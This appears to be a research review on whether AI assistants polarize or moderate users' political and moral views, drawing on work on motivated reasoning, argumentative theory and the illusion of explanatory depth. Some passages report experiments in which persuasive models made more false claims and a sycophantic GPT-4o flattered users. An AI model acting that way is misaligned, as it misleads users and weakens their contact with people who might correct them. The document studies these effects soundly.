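Some political psychologists think well-informed people are more partisan than everyone else, even though they have usually met the other side's arguments. These psychologists argue that people use knowledge and skill largely to defend conclusions they already like, so the most knowledgeable and skilled partisans end up furthest apart. This is called the *sophistication effect*. If it is real, an assistant that writes expert arguments for anyone who asks might make ordinary people as partisan as experts.

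### Knowledge as ammunition

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, predicted that politically knowledgeable people would be the most biased because they "possess greater ammunition" against unwelcome facts and arguments. They tested this on two groups of students, 126 and 136, from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. The students did two tasks, one on gun control and one on affirmative action, and stated their position on each topic before and after the task. They also took a 17-question political knowledge quiz. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issues to other students.

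In one task, the students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. The most knowledgeable third chose 70% to 75% of their arguments from organisations on their own side. In the other task, everyone rated four arguments from each side. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent four to seven seconds longer on an opposing argument than on one from their own side. When Taber and Lodge asked the second group to list their thoughts, the knowledgeable students were especially likely to attack the other side's arguments.

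To measure polarization, the researchers fitted a line predicting each student's later position from the earlier one. A slope above 1 means that the students' positions spread apart. (Subtracting 1 gives the slope that He and colleagues use in their Martingale Score.)

| Task and topic | Slope, least knowledgeable third | Slope, most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 |
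| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Rating arguments, affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Rating arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 |

The most knowledgeable third polarized in every row, though both gun control figures pass only a lenient test of statistical significance, and each figure comes from about 40 students. The less knowledgeable students may have looked moderate partly because they answered less consistently, which lowers a slope. In the last row, earlier positions accounted for 82% of the variation in later ones among the most knowledgeable students, but only 36% among the least knowledgeable.

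### A table that is easy to misread

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) looked at skill with numbers instead of political knowledge. They gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test and a single problem. Some had to judge, from the results of an invented skin cream trial, whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't.

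| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Many more people used the cream than went without it, so the two groups have to be compared by proportion. Of the 298 users, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 non-users, so the cream made things worse. Two shortcuts make it seem to work. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, and the other is to compare those 223 with the 107 non-users who got better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version 25.2% of users and 16.4% of non-users got better, so the cream helped. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts always gave the wrong answer.

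The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had fallen and the number where it had risen.

Overall, 59% of the participants got their problem wrong. On the skin cream problem, numerate people did better whatever their politics. On the gun control problem, partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side. The difference was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy. The extra 20 points are a rough estimate, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

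Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that numerate people tend to calculate when they dislike the answer a first glance suggests. Suppose a numerate conservative glances at the table and thinks the handgun ban reduced crime. He dislikes this, so he works out the proportions and finds that the ban increased it. If his first glance instead suggests that the ban increased crime, he stops there and gets the answer wrong. A less numerate conservative also gets the second case wrong, and in the first case he cannot correct his initial impression. The figures fit this account. High numeracy raised a conservative's chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points when the answer was welcome and by only 3 when it was not. For liberals the figures were 32 and 11.

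Numeracy helped partisans catch more of the mistakes that hurt their own side, and it didn't make them worse at reading unwelcome evidence. This differs from the popular picture of clever people inventing excuses. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that partisans were motivated to reason but did not engage in motivated reasoning. In the example, the conservative's wishes determine whether he checks the table, but once he checks it he calculates correctly. If that is right, the experiment gives little support to Kahan's larger theory that people reason in ways that protect their standing in their group. Partisans could still end up further apart, but the remedy would be to get them to check welcome evidence as carefully as unwelcome evidence.

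*Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) raises a different doubt, which is that people's political identity in experiments of this kind tends to correlate with their prior beliefs about the facts. A liberal who has read several studies finding that gun laws reduce crime has good reason to double-check a table that seems to show the opposite. Numerate people may rely more heavily on such prior beliefs, which would produce the same pattern even if party loyalty had no effect on their reasoning.

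### How much of the effect survives

The first attempts to repeat the result mostly succeeded. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues count four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters and an Australian study about climate change. After an early attempt failed, Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2017) objected that participants in that study had solved a series of such problems, whereas Kahan's had each solved one. Kahan and Peters also blamed failures on small, unrepresentative samples.

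Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to answer that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original number, from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

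People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the original topic, partisan bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the statistical test for the difference was inconclusive. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and the evidence for it was weak.

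Other large studies mostly had similar results. Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, mainly British, giving some of them the skin cream problem and the others a table about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalisation. Participants' politics influenced their answers about immigration, but no more so among the more numerate. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase bias, although Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed.

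In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) grouped their 1,000 participants in two ways. Numerate people were no more biased than others when grouped by political identity, but they were more biased when grouped by their prior beliefs about gun control. Tappin and colleagues' explanation would predict this pattern, but Stagnaro and colleagues looked for it in their own data and did not find it. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also tested whether numeracy increases bias, but the result was inconclusive.

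The evidence still supports an ordinary partisan bias. People misread unwelcome data more often than welcome data, by about nine points in the best sample. The claim that numeracy enlarges this bias has lost most of its support. Taber and Lodge's version of the claim has not had a comparable test, because they studied political knowledge and verbal arguments, and a person can know many arguments but be poor at fractions. Their version therefore rests largely on two small groups of students. Tappin and colleagues note that the most sophisticated American partisans often disagree most about the facts, but that pattern has several possible causes.

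### The expert's arsenal

The step from these studies to AI is an argument with two premises and a conclusion.

1. Knowledgeable people are more partisan because they have more arguments for their own side.
2. An assistant gives anyone those arguments.
3. So people who use assistants will become as partisan as knowledgeable people are now.

The first premise's causal claim is weak because Taber and Lodge did not give some students more arguments than others. They sorted the students by a quiz with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, and knowing this doesn't help in an argument about handguns. Someone who knows it probably follows politics closely, and so is also likely to care about the outcome, have politically active friends and have practice at arguing. Any of these could explain the polarization.

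Taber and Lodge's theory requires both a motive, which strong feelings supply, and an opportunity, which knowledge supplies. Kahan and colleagues think the motive comes from belonging to a group. One person's opinion on gun control has practically no effect on policy, but a person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. An assistant can add to the opportunity, but it does not give a lukewarm user the group ties that supply the motive.

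This narrows the worry to people who feel strongly but know little, because they already have the motive to defend their views and lack only the arguments. If the arsenal argument is sound, their views should harden most when they get an assistant, while people who feel strongly and know a great deal should change little. An experiment could test this by having participants read the other side's arguments and giving a random half of them an assistant to use as they read.

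### What an assistant can supply

The second premise requires assistants to write good arguments, and they do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models that were trying to persuade them. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Participants who only read a 200-word message, which is closer to an essay on request, moved by about 7 points.

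The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, adds that the arguments most densely packed with information tended to be the least accurate. Someone who asks an assistant for the strongest case may therefore get more false claims along with more true ones. People also examine arguments less closely when they agree with them, so he is less likely to notice the false ones.

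*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* matched AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash bonuses. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points in typed conversations, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply, and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. That advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can deliver.

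It is less clear that people can learn to use arguments like these themselves. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance, even though they had years of practice at absorbing arguments. Persuading a stranger differs from defending one's own beliefs, but both depend on finding the right point at the right moment.

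Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students raised objections unprompted as they read. The man with the vegetarian sister would have to remember his essay at dinner and recognise which part of it answers her. If the essay defends grazing on land too poor for crops, and she asks how much of the meat he eats comes from such land, he may have no answer. He could ask the assistant, but he would have to use his phone at the table.

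An assistant can also present the other side's case and do the calculation that some of Kahan's participants skipped. Anyone can give it the gun control table and ask which conclusion the data support, and a competent model will compare the proportions whichever answer the user hopes for. If everyone did this, the partisan gap on that task should largely close, since it arose because some people never worked out the proportions. But people who like their first impression have little reason to ask. Partisans might use an assistant the way Kahan's numerate participants used their own skills, only when the evidence looked bad for their side.

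Unrequested help avoids this problem. For some participants, Yu and Opfer drew the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length, which made the proportions visible. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, whether the data supported or contradicted the participants' politics. By analogy, an assistant that points out the right comparison whenever a user pastes in a table would help people on both sides, including those content with the wrong answer.

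### Changing opponents' minds and hardening supporters

Persuasive arguments could still harden the views of people who already agree with them, but evidence that AI changes opponents' minds does not show that they do. Supporters have often already heard a fact that may be new to opponents. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those with relatively high agreement, though the researchers note that the second group had less room to move. The experiment also did not test whether supporters became harder to persuade afterwards.

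The results for opponents are also evidence against the idea that partisans can resist any argument they dislike. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The debaters had chosen policies they expected to argue for most successfully, so fewer people would presumably change sides on abortion or gun control.

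Persuasive arguments can therefore push people apart or pull them together, depending on which view they support. Suppose the man rates the acceptability of eating meat at 70 out of 100 and his sister rates it at 30. If each reads a short case for the other's view and moves by 7 points, the gap between them falls from 40 points to 26. If each reads a case for their own view and moves half as far, because much of it is familiar, the gap grows to 47. Stronger arguments would make either change larger.

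## Reasoning alone with an assistant instead of with an opponent

The man who eats meat could argue the question with his sister instead of with the assistant. According to one influential theory, he would reason better that way, because people reason well with an opponent but badly alone.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. The traditional view, that reasoning exists to correct our intuitions and give us more accurate beliefs, does not easily explain why people who think a question over often just find excuses for their first answer.

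The theory starts from a problem in communication. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but they can't believe everything, and if they believed only people they trusted, they would miss much that is true. Arguments help by giving listeners reasons they can weigh for themselves. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take one subway line when Martin tells her to take another. She may well ignore him. But if he adds that her line wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans.

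If reasoning evolved for such exchanges, people should treat the arguments they make differently from the arguments they hear. Speakers should show *myside bias*, the tendency to produce and favour reasons for one's own position, since reasons for the other side don't help persuade others of it. They should also be lazy, because giving the first decent reason and waiting for an objection takes less effort than anticipating them all. Listeners should be more demanding, so that bad arguments don't mislead them, yet fair enough to accept a good argument from an opponent. When people disagree but all want the right answer, each builds the case for one side and the others check it. Someone thinking alone has the same habits but nobody else to check their arguments.

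Mercier sorts situations by how much dialogue and how much disagreement they involve. The last column below extends his scheme to assistants, which he did not discuss.

| Situation | What Mercier expects | Similar use of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone about a firm opinion | People find mostly supporting reasons and accept weak ones | None |
| Talking with people who agree | Supporting reasons pile up with little scrutiny, and views may become more extreme | Asking for the case for one's own side |
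| Reading an inconclusive argument against a firm opinion, with no chance to discuss it | Readers think of objections that nobody answers, so the argument fails or backfires | Reading a summary of the other side and asking nothing further |
| Talking with people who disagree | Each side tests the other's reasons, and the best-defended view gains ground | Arguing with an assistant that takes the other side |

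### A puzzle that groups solve better

The best-known evidence that people reason better in groups than alone comes from a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break it. Only about 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in experiments that Mercier and Sperber review, the success rate reached 80% when people worked in groups.

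A vote would not produce this improvement because, as *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) points out, pooling judgments reinforces an error that most members share. Groups also don't seem to defer to whoever looks cleverest. According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most people changed their answer only after someone convinced them it was wrong. Intelligence correlates only modestly with success on the puzzle (0.33), so the cleverest member would often have been a poor guide.

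Larger collections of discussions show smaller benefits. In *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), people solved the puzzle alone, discussed it by text chat and then answered again. The share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. In *DeliChess* (2026), groups' average performance on chess puzzles improved after discussion, but performance rose in only 157 of 321 cases and fell in 114.

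Both tasks have a correct answer, and on the card puzzle one person can demonstrate it to the rest. The man's sister has no such demonstration that eating animals is wrong. Mercier reports that discussion also helps with less clear-cut tasks, such as medical diagnosis and economic forecasting, provided the participants disagree about something and share an interest in getting the answer right. Relatives arguing about meat don't always share that interest.

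The disagreement need not be about the main question. In *Replies to Critics*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) discuss twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. All twelve opposed slavery, so they might have talked one another into demanding immediate emancipation, which Mercier and Sperber consider unrealistic for the time. Instead they concentrated on ending the trade, perhaps because they disagreed about methods and so still had something to argue about. By the same reasoning, an assistant that accepted a user's moral aims could still be a useful opponent if it questioned the steps from those aims to his conclusion.

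### Rejecting one's own argument

Group experiments can't easily show whether people judge the same argument differently depending on who made it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to test this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 Americans to choose and explain an answer to each of five short logic problems. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds.

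For one problem, the reminder falsely attributed to participants an answer they had not given, and presented their real answer and explanation as the other person's. About half didn't notice, and 56% of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they weren't simply rejecting anything that came from a stranger. The share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

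A second experiment with 174 people gave nearly the same result, with 58% rejecting their own argument. This time the participants gave a quick answer, then wrote a justification and could revise their answer. Most kept their first answer, and they were no more likely to abandon a wrong one than a right one, so writing down their reasons had not helped them notice when those reasons were bad.

People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, and those who noticed were excluded from the analysis. The remaining participants may have held their answers less firmly than most people hold their moral views. But moral views can be less fixed than they seem. Trouche and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions. Many participants missed the change and then gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of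 their original answers.

### Whether people judge opposing arguments fairly

The claim that listeners are fair seems to conflict with some classic experiments on motivated reasoning. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students gave lower ratings to the study they disliked, and Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students attacked the other side's arguments. Mercier and Sperber accept in their 2019 replies that evidence of deep bias against challenging reasons would count against their theory.

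They answer that people in such experiments are mostly producing arguments. A student who reads an unwelcome study thinks of objections to it, and because the study's author isn't there to answer them, he may finish more convinced of his own view than when he began. In a conversation the author could respond, and the success of groups suggests that people then recognise good arguments from the other side.

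This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any unfair judgment could be blamed on objections the reader silently produced. Mercier and Sperber concede that producing arguments is hard to separate from evaluating them, even in a live discussion. Guess and Coppock found that both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. This gives Mercier and Sperber some support, since people who judged opposing evidence very unfairly should not have moved with it.

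Other critics, including Evans and Frankish, object that reasoning also helps individuals think for themselves. Mercier and Sperber accept that this may be another function, but argue that the apparent defects of reasoning make more sense if its main function is argument. The theory's implications for assistants depend only on whether people are less careful with arguments they make than with arguments they hear, whatever reasoning evolved to do.

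### Two predictions about an agreeing assistant

That difference supports two opposed predictions. The pessimistic one is that bias should grow, as in a discussion among people who already agree, because an agreeing assistant gives the user more supporting reasons and removes the opponent who would have tested them. The optimistic one is that the user should reject weak arguments he would have accepted from himself, because the assistant's arguments come from outside and he should examine them as a listener does.

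Participants in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues thought that the argument came from someone else and that it contradicted their own answer, so the results support the optimistic prediction less than they seem to. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper suggests that the contradiction matters more than the source. When people agree with a conclusion, they check the argument for it superficially, even if someone else wrote it, and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. A man who asks for the best case for eating meat already agrees with its conclusion, so he will probably read it more like his own thoughts than like his sister's objections.

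Researchers could test this by showing people their own argument for a view they still hold, and telling half of them that an assistant wrote it. If that half judged the argument more critically, the optimistic prediction would have some support.

Hearing a case for their own side may also affect people less than the pessimistic prediction suggests. Mercier and Sperber describe a 1980 experiment in which Koriat and colleagues asked general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Asking people for reasons supporting their answer did not change their overconfidence, apparently because they had already thought of such reasons unprompted. Asking for reasons against it made them much less overconfident. An assistant's supporting reasons could still have an effect, since they are often better than the ones people find alone. But the experiment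 suggests that never hearing an objection contributes more to overconfidence than hearing another supporting reason does.

An assistant's effect therefore depends largely on what it replaces. People who think alone about a view they hold tend to overlook counterarguments, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant often supplied them. Such an assistant may be a better check on someone's views than thinking alone, but a worse one than talking with a person who disagrees.

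### Arguing one's own side against an AI

An assistant can also play the opponent. For *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Most of them debated or discussed a political issue, such as postal voting or oil drilling, with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers told some to argue for their own view and others against it, and the chatbot always opposed the side the participant was arguing. A comparison group of 58 people wrote essays alone, for or against their own view.

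People who argued their own side against the chatbot moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than people who wrote an essay for their own side (p = 0.017). The conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes, and their tone mattered little. A combative chatbot reduced the gap in how participants felt about the two sides roughly as much as a cooperative one did, although Zhu and colleagues had expected it to make people defend their views more stubbornly.

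This chatbot opposed its users, so the result supports Mercier's claim that people reason better when someone answers back. It isn't evidence that ordinary or sycophantic assistants open people's minds. The experiment had no conversations between people for comparison, so it can't show whether a human opponent would have done as well.

The participants who argued against their own view were in a situation closer to using an agreeing assistant, because the chatbot defended what they really believed. They moved 0.20 SD less towards the other side than people who had argued for their own view. They also reported understanding the other side's perspective 0.53 SD less well than people who had written an essay against their own view without AI. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing a fluent AI defend participants' real opinions discouraged them from reconsidering those opinions. However, 17.3%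 of the people with this assignment never argued against the chatbot.

Each comparison with essays uses only some of the 58 people who wrote them, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the study was too small for strong claims about the benefit of an AI partner. The comparison between the two ways of using the chatbot is more reliable because 469 people talked to it. Some benefits also faded. When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new topic, those who had argued their own side no longer felt more warmly towards people on the other side. A third of the original participants had dropped out, Republicans and women more often than others.

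### Whether sycophantic AI makes people harder to talk to

An agreeing assistant could also weaken the check that other people provide by making conversation with them less appealing. Ibrahim and colleagues investigated this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In one, 592 people described a personal problem and named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice. They discussed the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 SD) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD).

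The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, except for a control group, which had none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

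These effects are small. Participants who used the sycophantic version spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, and were no less intellectually humble. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and removed validating language from the neutral version's replies. So the difference between a sycophantic assistant and an ordinary one would probably be smaller than in the study.

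No one has run the same test with politics or contested moral questions. The feeling of having talked something through enough may matter most there, because it could end a discussion before an opponent joins it. The man might still enjoy dinner with his sister but see no reason to bring up meat. But many Americans already avoid political discussion, which is why Zhu and colleagues looked for an artificial opponent. An assistant that disagreed would provide an opponent for someone who would never have raised the question with anyone.

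## Having an assistant explain one's own position

An opponent can also ask how a proposal is supposed to work. Suppose the government plans a tax on meat, and the man with the vegetarian sister strongly opposes it. If she asks him at dinner what the tax would do to farms and people's diets, he may have much less to say than he expected. Some psychologists think this small embarrassment makes people's opinions more moderate. He could avoid the embarrassment by asking an assistant beforehand to explain the tax, or why he is right to oppose it.

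### Locks, bicycles and earthquakes

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they understand how something works, which lasts until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described it in 2002, and *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) sets out their procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a cylinder lock. They rated themselves again after writing a step-by-step causal explanation of how each device worked, after answering a question that tests real understanding, such as how to pick the lock, and after reading an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain the devices.

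People overestimated how well they understood devices and natural processes such as earthquakes, but they judged their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and recipes more accurately. Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons. An explanation has no obvious end, unlike a fact such as the capital of Brazil, so it is hard to tell in advance whether one's own would be good enough. People also seldom have to explain anything fully, so they have few past failures to learn from. And they confuse what they can see with what they know, which may be why the illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. Lawson later gave people drawings of bicycles with parts such as the chain missing, and almost half could not complete them correctly.

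### Explaining a policy

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the procedure to politics. In the experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a higher retirement age and merit pay for teachers, and then explained how two of them would work. After they explained the policies, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. Among the 87 people who had also stated their positions beforehand, attitude extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, where 0 is the midpoint of the opinion scale and 3 is either end. These people might have felt obliged to moderate their stated positions after a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their positions only afterwards. Their average extremity was 1.19.

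A second experiment tested whether any careful thought would have the same effect. In it, 47 people explained how policies worked, while 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Only the people who explained became more moderate. A reason can rest on a value or a rule, so people can give one without knowing how the policy works. However, the difference between the two groups' changes in extremity was borderline statistically significant. In a third experiment, people with the strongest views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group after explaining a policy than after listing reasons.

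Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Once again, explaining a policy lowered people's claimed understanding of it, but their positions remained as extreme as before. Justifying an existing belief strengthened it, which had not happened overall in the original experiment.

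Other researchers have also failed to find moderation. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after its period of political conflict, using more controversial policies. People who articulated their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions on it. In Yılmaz's two replications, with 241 and 250 people, explaining a policy did not even lower claimed understanding more than listing reasons did. The humbling effect is therefore fairly well supported, though not in every study. The effect on extremity has mostly failed to replicate in much larger samples.

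Moral views may be especially resistant to change through explanation. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, had 80 students explain how ChatGPT produces its answers. Afterwards, the students claimed to understand it less well, but they were no more critical of handing in its text as schoolwork. The same paper describes a 2022 study by Sloman and Vives, in which explaining a policy moderated people's views when they judged it by its consequences, but not when a sacred value was at stake. The man can try to explain how a meat tax would change what people buy, but his belief that eating animals is acceptable doesn't involve a mechanism he could explain.

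### How an assistant could preserve the illusion

The argument about AI starts from the claim that people learn how little they understand something when they fail to explain it. An assistant supplies a fluent explanation within seconds, so that failure never happens. People therefore keep their illusion of understanding, or add to it by mistaking the assistant's understanding for their own, and any extreme views that depend on the illusion stay extreme.

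That last step is the weakest, because an assistant that prevents people from discovering their own ignorance keeps them extreme only if the discovery would have made them more moderate. Either way, the assistant may leave them overrating their knowledge, which could affect how carefully they listen to someone who knows more.

There is better support for the claim that failing to explain something exposes the illusion of understanding it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. A man who had an assistant explain the meat tax could still become less sure that he understood the tax after trying to tell a child how a zip works.

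An assistant also takes away less than the argument implies. Rozenblit and Keil themselves say that people seldom have to explain anything fully, so most opponents of a meat tax would never have had to explain it, with or without AI. An assistant can prevent only the few failed explanations that would otherwise have happened, perhaps at dinner or while writing to a newspaper.

### Borrowed understanding

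The illusion could still grow if people take credit for explanations they have only looked up. In nine experiments published in 2015, the psychologist Matthew Fisher and two colleagues, including Keil, tested this with internet searches. Half of the participants searched for answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, and the other half received the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even in experiments where the search had turned up nothing useful.

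*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found the same inflated confidence for topics that people had looked up. But people who saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations were just as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews made the explanations feel familiar. If so, an assistant that gives one answer without a list of results might inflate confidence less than a search engine.

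A small experiment suggests that chatbots inflate people's sense of how well they can explain something. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four everyday questions, such as how zips work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations written in advance. A second group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third got no explanations. The students rated how well they could explain each topic, wrote their explanations and then rated what they had written.

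The chatbot group's ratings fell the most, by 0.54 points more than in the group that only read the texts and 0.90 points more than in the group given nothing. Reading alone added about 0.36 points to the illusion, but that difference could be due to chance. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a separate report of the experiment, adds that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the readers did. Both groups had received the same information, so asking for it seems to have made the chatbot group absorb less.

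The fall in their ratings also shows that, despite using the chatbot, they noticed the gap as soon as they had to write without help. The assistant might only postpone embarrassment for the man in the meat tax example until his sister asked him a question. But each group had only about 34 students, and the result may not apply to political views, since few people have political loyalties about zips.

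Recent findings differ on how large the problem is. In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026) had students learn how wind turbines work from either an 18-page document or a conversation with AI. They compared students' judgments of their learning with test scores and found at most a weak sign of an AI-related illusion of learning for memorised facts, and none for applying the knowledge. In a study of about 500 people, reported in Live Science's *The more that people use AI*, those who used ChatGPT on reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate self-assessments. This result is less directly relevant because getting an answer right with help is different from understanding a subject.

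*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. Advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong, and even when people had an incentive to be accurate.

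The closest evidence on politics comes from *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026), which analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed subjects such as unemployment and crime rates with a chatbot. Users gained more confidence in their understanding when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's replies. More explanation was associated with greater knowledge only through users' engagement, which the researchers measured from words that signal reasoning or doubt. A passive user could therefore have become more confident without learning much, though these findings are correlations. The chatbot was instructed to guide people through the evidence without giving them final answers, so an ordinary assistant that simply answers might leave more users passive.

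#### Asking the user to explain first

If the trouble is that people never try to explain, an assistant could ask them to. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the law school study's researchers suggest this, and that most of their participants had stopped after one exchange with ChatGPT.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a version of the idea with 85 students and recent graduates. On a task about an academic concept, users of a standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 when they had to write down what they had learned. Users of a chatbot designed to have them explain the concept themselves rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The difference in scores could have been due to chance, and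 the experiment had no group that worked without AI.

Lepennetier and colleagues found that students who had to explain wind turbines before talking to the AI were later worse at applying what they had learned than students who went straight to the conversation, especially if they knew little about the subject to begin with. Someone who knows almost nothing about a policy may need to read an explanation before trying to write one.

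### What a good explanation can teach

People who feel that they understand a policy better after reading about it may be right. The man might learn from a good account of the meat tax that the government could return the money to poorer households, which would weaken his objection that the tax is unfair to them. His sister might learn that a tax falling mainly on beef could lead people to buy more chicken, and so increase the number of animals killed. Each would then have a reason to hold a less simple view, even though neither had failed to explain the policy.

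Fernbach and colleagues similarly suggest that citizens who learn how policies work may become more willing to compromise. *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025), an experiment on gun control, supports the idea that information itself can narrow disagreement. So do Conlon and Schwardmann's results, in which people with opposite leanings converged more when the assistant stated more facts. If so, assistants could moderate views by informing people, perhaps more reliably than by humbling them.

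Having an assistant explain one's own position would work only if people retained what they read and could use it. In *Learning by Chatting* (2026), people who had studied nutrition with ChatGPT were less likely to interpret a real food label correctly than people who had used Google. Links to sources may not help much. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* found that people who had read an AI summary had little motivation to open the web pages listed beside it.

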